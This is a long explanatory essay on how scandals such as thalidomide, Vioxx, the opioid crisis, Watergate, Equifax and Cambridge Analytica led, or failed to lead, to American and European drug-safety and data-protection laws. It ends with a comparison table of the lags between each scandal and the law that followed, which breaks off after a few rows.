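The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities, including missing arms and legs, in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. In September 1960, an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the safety tests were inadequate. The drug would have gone on sale automatically after 60 days, so Kelsey kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, and Richardson-Merrell gave up its application the following March.

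Most Americans knew nothing about this until 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments 87 days later, on 10 October, less than 11 months after the German withdrawal. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

The United States did not escape entirely. The 1938 Act let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Women who took tablets from this supply in early pregnancy had ten babies with deformities, and Discover's estimate of 17 also includes cases where the mother had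 obtained the drug abroad. Thousands of Americans were still taking thalidomide when the *Post* story appeared, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill predated the thalidomide scandal. He began hearings on drug prices in December 1959 and introduced the bill in April 1961. It would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. A Senate committee had weakened it badly by June 1962. Kefauver's staff then gave the *Post* the tip about Kelsey, so the bill's supporters helped to open the policy window themselves. Mintz, in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, credits the story with persuading the press and the public that drugs needed sustained regulation. Lower prices had been Kefauver's original aim, but Congress removed most of the provisions meant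 to achieve them, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, and passed the ones on safety and efficacy.

The thalidomide near miss produced a law faster than the 1937 deaths did. One reason is that newspapers could print photographs of European children harmed by the drug, so nobody had to imagine the harm. Another is that the American escape had depended on one official. Seidman attributes it to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on. The FDA also came out of the episode with credit, so Congress could give it more power without seeming to reward failure. Bank supervisors had no such credit after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. After a near miss with no victims anywhere, people would have to imagine the harm.

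### The efficacy rule and the harm it did not address

The 1962 law required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug has its claimed effect. It also stopped new drugs from being approved automatically after 60 days, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA decides that the company has provided enough evidence.

In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the efficacy requirement had little to do with the scandal. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 Act, as Kelsey in effect did. Their criticism is right about the efficacy requirement, which proved the most expensive part of the law.

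Other parts of the law did address the careless distribution that harmed American babies. A company now had to send the FDA the results of its animal tests and a plan for human trials before giving a drug to anyone, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent. But animal tests might not have revealed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic", points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. It does cause them in rabbits, so the result would have depended on which species a company chose.

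The efficacy rule addressed a real problem, though not the one in the news. Congress applied it to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 as well as to new ones. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 of these older products and found 1,051 ineffective.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of how the 1962 law had affected the supply of new drugs. He used trends in demand before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives his main result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, the ones that still reached the market should have been better on average. Peltzman found no sign of this. Drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before.

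Peltzman also found that a drug's sales changed little over its first four years, both before and after 1962. If advertising had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. On his estimates, which Seidman summarises, patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was like a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

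The study's main weakness is that it attributed the whole fall to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious, researchers may have already found the drugs that were easiest to find, and better science had made safety tests more expensive. These causes should also have affected Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

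Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the 1962 rules, America would have had a decline like Britain's. They estimated that the rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new American drug (by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3), which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. The comparison is imperfect because the study had only two years of British data from before 1962. It also probably understates the effect of the American law, because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but wrong to attribute the entire fall to it.

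The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Peltzman answered that any list of important drugs was subjective. At Senate hearings in 1973, Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but declined to argue about pharmacology. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that Britain had gained more from faster access than it had lost from side effects. Wardell's comparison had more influence than Peltzman's argument on the FDA, which had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claims that Americans were missing nothing.

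Practolol turned out to be a poor example of the harm caused by delaying drugs. It damaged some patients' eyes and caused abdominal scarring, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. One drug does not settle the argument, but it shows why counting delayed drugs is not enough to measure the harm from delay.

### Vioxx and the 2007 Act

By the 1990s the main complaint about the FDA was that it reviewed drugs too slowly. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of 12 months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote the study of the 1938 Act, attributes flaws in drug review to this kind of legislation, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Carpenter and others found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely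 to have safety problems later, although FDA analysts disputed the data. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them.

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial published in November 2000, patients taking it had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA wanted a stronger warning but could not order one, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002. On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it. That November the press published internal emails suggesting that Merck staff had worried about the heart risk for years. The same month David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told senators that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

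President George W. Bush signed the FDA Amendments Act on 27 September 2007, almost three years after Vioxx was withdrawn. Senators had proposed drug-safety bills in 2005 without success. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, made detailed proposals in September 2006. The FDA's review fees were due to expire at the end of September 2007, and the agency warned that it would have to prepare to lay off staff. This made the renewal a must-pass bill, and legislators added the safety provisions to it. A study published in May 2007, linking the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, had also revived public concern. The House passed the final bill by 405 votes to 7.

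The 1938 and 1962 laws had set conditions for putting a drug on the market. Once a drug was approved, the FDA's main power was to withdraw it, which the agency was reluctant to do when the drug helped many patients. The 2007 Act gave it less drastic powers. The FDA can order a company to carry out further safety studies, change a warning label or restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a drug, and it can fine companies that refuse. The act also told the FDA to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm, rather than waiting for doctors to report it. These provisions closely matched the problems in the scandal, and were meant partly to prevent another long argument like the one over the Vioxx label.

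Another part of the act requires companies and universities to publish the results of most trials on a government website, normally within a year of finishing. This requirement was as much a response to a separate scandal as to Vioxx. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The requirement has been much weaker in practice than the act's safety powers. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of a violation until 2021. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* found that only 41% of trials had reported their results on time.

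### Contaminated injections and the 2013 Act

In autumn 2012, steroid injections contaminated with mould caused an outbreak of meningitis and other infections. More than 750 people fell ill and at least 64 died. The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, had made the injections. Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for individual patients and do not need FDA approval for each one, but this company was shipping thousands of vials across the country like a manufacturer. The FDA had inspected the company and sent it a warning letter in 2006, but failed to follow up, partly because courts had left the agency's powers over compounders unclear.

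President Obama signed the Drug Quality and Security Act on 27 November 2013, nearly 14 months after health officials announced the outbreak. The act created a category of large compounders that register with the FDA, submit to inspections and follow manufacturing standards. But registration is voluntary, and companies that do not register remain mainly under state supervision. Compounders still sell unapproved products on a large scale, as they did with copies of popular weight-loss drugs during the shortages that began in 2022.

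The other half of the act requires companies to trace prescription drugs electronically from factory to pharmacy. This half was meant to catch counterfeit and stolen medicines, a problem unrelated to the outbreak. Congress allowed ten years for the full system, and the FDA then delayed enforcement. In 2024 the agency gave the smallest pharmacies until November 2026, 13 years after the act was signed.

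### The slow case of opioids

The opioid crisis killed far more people than these scandals combined, yet Congress took much longer to act. The FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin in December 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release would reduce abuse. By early 2001, national newspapers were reporting widespread addiction and overdoses. OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty in May 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to 17,000 in 2017.

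President Trump signed the SUPPORT Act on 24 October 2018, more than 17 years after the first national coverage and over 11 years after the guilty plea. Congress had passed a law on addiction in 2016, but it mainly funded treatment and prevention. The 2018 Act required drug makers and distributors to report suspicious orders to a central federal database, raised the fines for failing to do so, and gave the FDA new powers over opioid packaging.

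A law enacted in April 2016 made it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration to halt suspicious drug shipments immediately. Drug distributors had lobbied for the law, and it passed both chambers of Congress without a recorded vote. The *Washington Post* and the television programme *60 Minutes* exposed its effects in October 2017, and the congressman who had championed it withdrew as Trump's nominee to lead national drug policy. The 2018 Act left the law in place.

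This case moved slowly, partly because the deaths occurred one at a time, over many years and in many places, so no single event focused attention. Purdue blamed people who abused the drug, and many patients in pain did need opioids. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, doctors and the FDA itself also shared the blame. States and cities turned to the courts instead, and won settlements worth more than $50 billion. The settlements also imposed some duties that a statute might have, such as limits on marketing and closer monitoring of orders. The scandal began before the 2007 Vioxx law, but in July 2025 the FDA used its powers under that law to order stronger warnings about long-term opioid use.

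### Why premarket approval has lasted

The approval requirement has survived for more than 60 years, despite economists' criticism and several presidents who wanted less regulation. Mulligan notes that the president's annual economic report cited Peltzman's findings in 1975, 1987 and 1989. The reforms that followed mostly sped up approval or made it easier to sell cheap copies of old drugs, and none removed the efficacy rule.

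Part of the reason is that the rule is easy to enforce. A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, whereas one that fails to publish a trial result can carry on unless the FDA acts against it. The requirement also has supporters inside the industry. Large drug companies have spent decades building the staff and laboratories to meet it, and they benefit when smaller rivals can't. Insurers and doctors rely on approval as a sign that a drug works. The fees also help, because they pay for much of the FDA's drug review and have shortened the delays that Wardell complained about.

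Political blame has the same effect. Patients harmed by an approved drug can testify before Congress, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know that they would have. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner of the 1970s who could not find any congressional hearing on a failure to approve a drug. That changed in the late 1980s, when AIDS activists demanded faster access to treatment, and in 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, with further trials to follow. The agency has also defended its own position. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials who took every opportunity to extend their influence over drug companies and doctors.

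Recent changes have both loosened and tightened drug oversight. A government funding law of December 2022 ended the requirement to test drugs on animals, but it also let the FDA insist that follow-up trials be under way before it grants early approval. In April 2025 the Trump administration began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said it would spare drug reviewers. That June the agency announced vouchers that shorten reviews to one or two months for drugs it considers national priorities. But it has been stricter about disclosure. It published more than 200 past letters rejecting or delaying drugs in July 2025 and threatened companies over misleading advertisements that September.

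The largest change to the efficacy rule came in February 2026, when FDA leaders said that one main trial instead of two, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval. A 1997 law already allowed this, so the FDA did not need Congress to pass a new one. The review fees expire again at the end of September 2027, and the new Congress must decide by then whether to attach its own changes to the renewal.

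## Data protection: from the Privacy Act to Cambridge Analytica

Data protection law governs what governments and companies may do with information about identifiable people. American companies can collect such information without the kind of federal approval a drug maker needs to sell a medicine, and no general federal privacy law covers business. Congress has instead passed narrow laws after particular scandals. California and the European Union have passed broader laws, which large companies often apply well beyond those jurisdictions.

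### Watergate and the Privacy Act of 1974

On 27 June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, told the Senate's Watergate committee that the White House kept lists of political enemies and wanted to use tax audits and other federal powers against them. President Ford signed the Privacy Act 18 months later, on 31 December 1974. The lag is 30 months counting from the Watergate burglary of June 1972, but the burglary revealed little about government files.

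The law's main ideas came from a committee on computerised records that the health department set up in 1972. In its July 1973 report, the committee argued that no government database should be secret, that people should be able to see and correct their own records, and that officials should not use information for a new purpose without consent. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the Watergate committee, held hearings on government databanks in 1971 and introduced a privacy bill in May 1974.

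Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency must publish a notice describing each set of records it keeps on individuals. It may not share a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The widest exception, for "routine use", allows sharing for any purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the information. Ervin also wanted a permanent privacy board, but Ford opposed a new agency and Congress created a temporary study commission instead.

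The Privacy Act is still in force after almost 52 years. No regulator enforces it, so it depends heavily on lawsuits, and the Supreme Court made those harder to win in 2012 when it ruled that people cannot recover damages from the government under the act for distress alone. In 2025 unions sued under the act to stop staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency from accessing Social Security records. A district judge blocked the access, but the Supreme Court restored it that June while the case continued.

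### Judge Bork's video rentals

On 25 September 1987, during Senate hearings on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, the *Washington City Paper* published a list of 146 films that Bork's family had rented. A reporter had got the list by asking the video shop for it. The films were innocuous, but members of Congress from both parties were appalled, and one introduced a House bill within a month. President Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on 5 November 1988, just over 13 months after the article.

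The act bars video rental businesses from disclosing a customer's viewing history without consent, and lets customers sue for at least $2,500 each. The Senate version originally protected library records too, but its sponsors dropped that part after a dispute over how much access the FBI should have. The final law therefore covered little more than the kind of record in the article.

The right to sue has kept this narrow law in use long after the video shops closed. Customers have used it against streaming services and against websites that pass viewing data to Facebook. Netflix settled a case for $9 million in 2012. Congress amended the law in January 2013 so that customers could agree in advance to share what they watch online.

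### Breach notification in fifty states

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including the governor and every member of the legislature. Officials discovered the intrusion on 7 May but did not tell employees until late that month. Governor Gray Davis signed the first American breach-notification law on 25 September.

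When the payroll breach happened, California assembly member Joe Simitian already had a privacy bill pending that included breach notification as a minor provision. The breach made that provision the bill's main point. The law requires a company or state agency to tell California residents promptly if someone has obtained their names along with sensitive details such as Social Security numbers. It does not apply to encrypted data, which gives organisations a reason to encrypt.

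Californians soon received a notice that led to laws in the rest of the country. ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records to employers and insurers, had sold some to identity thieves posing as legitimate customers. California law required it to write to about 35,000 Californians, and without that law the scandal might have stayed hidden. After the press reported the letters on 14 February 2005, attorneys general in other states demanded the same warning for their residents, and ChoicePoint eventually notified more than 145,000 people.

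More than 20 states passed notification laws in 2005. Alabama became the last of the fifty states to pass one on 28 March 2018, a week after South Dakota. The Equifax breach of the previous year partly prompted both laws. After ChoicePoint, several congressional committees approved rival bills, but they disagreed over how serious a breach must be before a company has to report it and whether the federal rule should preempt stricter state ones. The House passed a notification bill in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Federal law now requires notification in particular fields, such as health records, but not from companies in general.

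The state breach-notification laws have lasted, and many states have since widened the data they cover or set firm deadlines for notice. Their measured benefit is modest. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft before and after states adopted the laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft resulting from breaches by about 6%. The estimate relies on complaints from victims, who often cannot tell how a thief got their details.

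In 1973, 1987 and 2002, lawmakers could easily picture themselves as victims, and in California they were victims. That may help explain why they acted quickly, but personal risk to lawmakers is not enough by itself to produce a law. In March 2023, hackers stole records from the health-insurance exchange for Washington, D.C., including those of members of Congress and their families, and no general federal law followed.

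### Snowden and the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was pending when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it on 25 January 2012. To become law, it needed the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

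American technology companies and their European allies lobbied hard against strict rules. Members of Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and campaigners showed in early 2013 that some members had copied wording from company papers. After the disclosures, the Parliament's civil liberties committee approved a strong text in October 2013, and the full Parliament passed it by 621 votes to 10 on 12 March 2014.

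Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, offer an explanation for the change. Foreign companies' money, expertise and political connections usually help them lobby. Once the public is paying attention, however, European politicians do not want to appear to take instructions from abroad, and consumer groups can use the companies' power as an argument against them. *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, an article by Kalyanpur and Newman for general readers, adds that even European companies suffered from seeming to be tools of American ones. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, a conference paper with the same argument, compares leaked position papers from business groups with five main parts of the law, according to its abstract.

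Moritz Laurer and Timo Seidl reach a similar conclusion by mapping which groups took the same side in the public debate before and after the leak. They credit the leak with "saving" the GDPR from dilution, but not with creating it. Data protection officials in the Commission had already written a demanding draft, and earlier European privacy law had put them in a position to do so.

Two provisions fit this account. The Commission proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, the Parliament asked for 5%, and the final figure was 4%. An unpublished draft from 2011 restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and agencies. The Commission removed this clause after American officials objected, the Parliament restored a version of it after Snowden's disclosures, and a weaker form became law.

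The effect was weaker among national governments. In October 2013, days after reports that the United States had monitored Angela Merkel's phone, European leaders declined to set a firm 2014 deadline for the law. The Council did not agree on its own position until June 2015. The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, almost 35 months after the first Snowden story and 51 months after the proposal. Both studies examine a single law, so they cannot show what would have happened without the leak. Even so, a somewhat weaker GDPR seems much more likely than no GDPR.

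The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for using personal data. People can ask to see or delete data about themselves, and an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. These rules apply mainly to companies and ordinary public bodies. National security is outside the law's scope, so the GDPR does little to stop the government surveillance that Snowden revealed.

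Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures to challenge Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers, and in July 2020 it struck down the replacement. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion over such transfers.

### Equifax and free credit freezes

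Equifax collects the borrowing histories that American lenders use to judge applicants. On 7 September 2017 it announced that hackers had stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The number of people affected was eventually put at about 147 million. Equifax had known about the breach since late July. The hackers had entered through a software flaw for which a patch had been available since March.

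A credit freeze prevents a credit bureau from releasing someone's file to new lenders, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name. Bureaus often charged up to $10 for one, so people had to pay to protect themselves from Equifax's mistake. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Brian Schatz proposed making freezes free eight days after Equifax announced the breach.

Congress made credit freezes free in a law that President Trump signed on 24 May 2018, eight and a half months after the Equifax breach became public. The provision was a small part of a banking law that loosened the Dodd-Frank rules, and it gave members something popular to cite. It also preempted state laws on credit freezes, some of which already made them free.

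The law did not require credit bureaus to improve their data security. A bill from Warren and Senator Mark Warner would have let a federal office inspect the bureaus' security and impose automatic fines for breaches, but Congress did not pass it. Starting in 2018, New York required credit bureaus to register with the state's financial regulator and follow its cybersecurity rules.

### Cambridge Analytica and the California ballot measure

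On 17 March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. About 300,000 people had installed a personality-quiz app that also collected information about their friends. Facebook had learned of this in December 2015, when the *Guardian* published a story that attracted much less attention. The company asked the consultancy to delete the data but did not tell the users. Governor Jerry Brown signed the California Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June 2018, 103 days after the March reports and 30 months after the *Guardian* story.

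Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had started a campaign for a privacy law in 2017. California lets citizens put a proposed law directly to voters if they gather enough signatures. The scandal helped the campaign, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018. Mactaggart spent about $3 million and submitted 629,000 signatures in May, when he needed roughly 366,000.

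Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day for taking it off the November ballot. The offer put pressure on the industry as well as the legislature. The measure would have let people sue companies over many kinds of violation, and amending it would have required a 70% vote in each chamber. An ordinary statute would be far easier to amend. Legislators took an internet privacy bill that had stalled the year before, replaced its text in the week before the deadline, and passed it unanimously.

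The resulting act gives Californians the right to know what data a large company holds about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. It lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves other enforcement to the attorney general. Companies accepted it partly because they expected to weaken it before it took effect in 2020.

They had little success, because Mactaggart went back to the voters. In November 2020, 56% approved a second measure that strengthened the law, created a dedicated privacy agency and required later amendments to further privacy protection. Enforcement began slowly. In September 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, its largest fine up to then but a small one for a company with annual sales of about $15 billion.

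The scandal would probably not have produced this law in 2018 without the ballot deadline, which worked much like a sunset clause in Congress. Most states and the federal government don't let citizens put laws on the ballot. But once California had a statute, other states could copy it, and a milder law that Virginia passed in March 2021 became the more common model. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

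### Fines and consent orders

Federal regulators filled part of the gap with settlements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Instead it negotiates a consent order, in which the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years, and faces fines if it breaks them. ChoicePoint paid $15 million in January 2006 and had to submit to an outside security audit every two years until 2026.

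Facebook had been under a consent order since 2012, so the FTC could penalise it for Cambridge Analytica and other violations. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. It also had to create a privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of new products and accept an independent assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally, as executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

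These duties resemble an oversight law, but the consent order does not bind Facebook's competitors. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters objected that it let Facebook collect as much data as before and protected its executives from further claims over past conduct. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the new order too, which the company denied.

In July 2019, Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and almost every state for at least $575 million. The settlement required Equifax to have its security regularly assessed by outsiders for 20 years, roughly what the failed Senate bill would have required of the whole industry. Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica, the maximum under the law that applied at the time. The GDPR, which took effect two months after the scandal broke, would have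 allowed a fine of more than £1 billion.

### Why federal privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024

The Cambridge Analytica scandal led to dozens of federal privacy bills, but they all faced the same two disputes. The first is whether a federal law should preempt state laws, as business groups and most Republicans want, or set a minimum that states can exceed, as many Democrats want. The second is whether individuals should be able to sue. Consumer groups regard such lawsuits as the only reliable enforcement, while companies believe that allowing them would lead to endless litigation.

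In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a compromise that would have preempted most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement too weak. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and a Californian, said in September that the bill protected people less than California's law did. It never reached the House floor.

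Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, then negotiated a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act, and published it in April 2024. Republican leaders in the House disliked the right to sue, and civil rights groups withdrew their support when a revised draft dropped protections against discrimination by algorithms. Rodgers cancelled the committee's vote on 27 June, shortly before it was due to begin.

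State laws have made a federal one harder to pass, at least in the short run. As the number of state laws grows, companies want a single standard more, but legislators from states with strong laws have more to lose. In June 2026, eight years after Cambridge Analytica, a House panel debated the main federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, which could reduce protection in some states. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the Republican bill as an intended alternative to Europe's rules. Supporters presented it as an extension of existing state laws, while opponents thought it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that it would stop the state from passing stronger protections later (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal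 act saying it would limit state* (2026)).

### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them on 13 September 2021, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. In one internal survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse. Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from some of the rules. In others, staff warned that a change to Facebook's feed rewarded angry posts.

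Facebook replied that the stories misrepresented its research. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with each problem thought Instagram helped than thought it did harm. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed, so they could not establish what had caused their distress. The company's knowledge is better documented than the harm. The documents clearly show that its staff discussed these risks while it reassured the public.

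Senators from both parties praised Haugen. In February 2022 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. It would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms to children such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act attracted much less attention, though it would address the concealment more directly by making platforms give approved researchers access to their data.

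The Senate passed the children's bill by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024, almost three years after the first stories, but the House never voted on it. Civil liberties groups argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability, and some feared that state officials would use the law against information for gay and transgender teenagers. House Republican leaders also worried about censorship. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, though a few, including Microsoft and Snap, supported it.

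House Republicans then drafted versions that dropped the duty of care and preempted more state law, but Senate sponsors and many parents' groups opposed them. In June 2026 House negotiators announced a bipartisan agreement with provisions on privacy and data brokers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). In September a subcommittee advanced a separate bill after replacing its ban on social media for children with a parental-consent rule (Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026)). More than five years after the leak, Congress has not passed a law on the conduct Haugen exposed.

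Haugen's case had many of the features that theories of policy windows associate with reform, including a sympathetic witness, documents and support from both parties. But the proposed remedies involved speech, and American courts limit how far legislatures can regulate it. California passed a law on the design of children's online services in September 2022, and a federal judge blocked it a year later on free-speech grounds.

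The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before the leak. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, and the EU adopted the law on 19 October 2022. It makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their services, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. The EU would almost certainly have passed the law without the leak, but the leak counts as a case of disclosure without legislation only for Congress.

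### Proposals to amend the GDPR

The GDPR has been in force since 25 May 2018, and regulators have used it to impose billions of euros in fines. Enforcement against the largest companies was slow at first, largely because most of them have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads their cases. The rules also have a downside. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but people would probably have valued some of the new apps that were never released.

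On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. Under the proposal, some data would no longer count as personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the people in it. Companies would find it easier to train AI models on personal data. They would have to report a breach only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

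*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, July 2026) reported that industry thought the changes were too slow, while digital-rights groups thought they went too far. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the Parliament's work, objected to letting AI systems process sensitive data to detect bias, because that implied AI needed fewer safeguards than other technology (IAPP, *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*).

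National governments have rejected the most far-reaching change. The position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It would still allow more use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards, and reduce the number of cookie banners. In the Parliament, a draft report from June would delete several of the proposed relaxations (Tar, 2026, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded (*Ranking*).

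Final negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament settles its position. On the proposal's first anniversary, a coalition of campaign groups, trade unions, academics and companies was still urging legislators not to weaken the law (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)). The Parliament approved a separate set of changes to the EU's AI Act in June 2026, only seven months after the Commission proposed them. The GDPR has proved harder to loosen, partly because regulators and campaign groups in every member state have a reason to defend it.

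## The cases side by side: speed, content and survival

Congress passed an oversight law after 14 of the 20 American scandals in the table below. The last four rows add laws from California, the European Union and Britain. Lags are in months. For scandals without a federal oversight law, the lag is counted up to 6 December 2026.

Some coding decisions affect the results. A case has a "pending bill" if the proposal that passed, or the leading one that failed, was already before legislators or voters on the trigger date. Older ideas that nobody had put into such a bill do not count. Equifax and FTX count as still waiting because the laws that followed them, on credit freezes and stablecoins, did not address the exposed conduct. The 2008 crisis was mainly a disaster, but several disclosure scandals came out of it.

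| Scandal | Trigger date | Law | Lag | Bill or deadline | Main new duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 15 Jul 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments | 3 | Pending bill | Approval before sale, with proof of efficacy | In force, evidence rule eased |
| Pecora hearings | 21 Feb 1933 | Securities Act, then Exchange Act | 3 | Neither | Reporting; new agency | In force |
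| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Oct 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8 | Pending bill | Approval before sale | In force, strengthened |
| Enron | 16 Oct 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 9.5 | Neither | Certification; reporting; audit; new agency | In force, narrowed |
| Bork's video rentals | 25 Sep 1987 | Video Privacy Protection Act | 13 | Neither | Consent | In force |
| Contaminated injections | Oct 2012 | Drug Quality and Security Act | 14 | Neither | Inspection; tracing | In force, tracing delayed |
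| Nixon's enemies lists | 27 Jun 1973 | Privacy Act | 18 | Neither | Reporting; consent | In force, harder to sue under |
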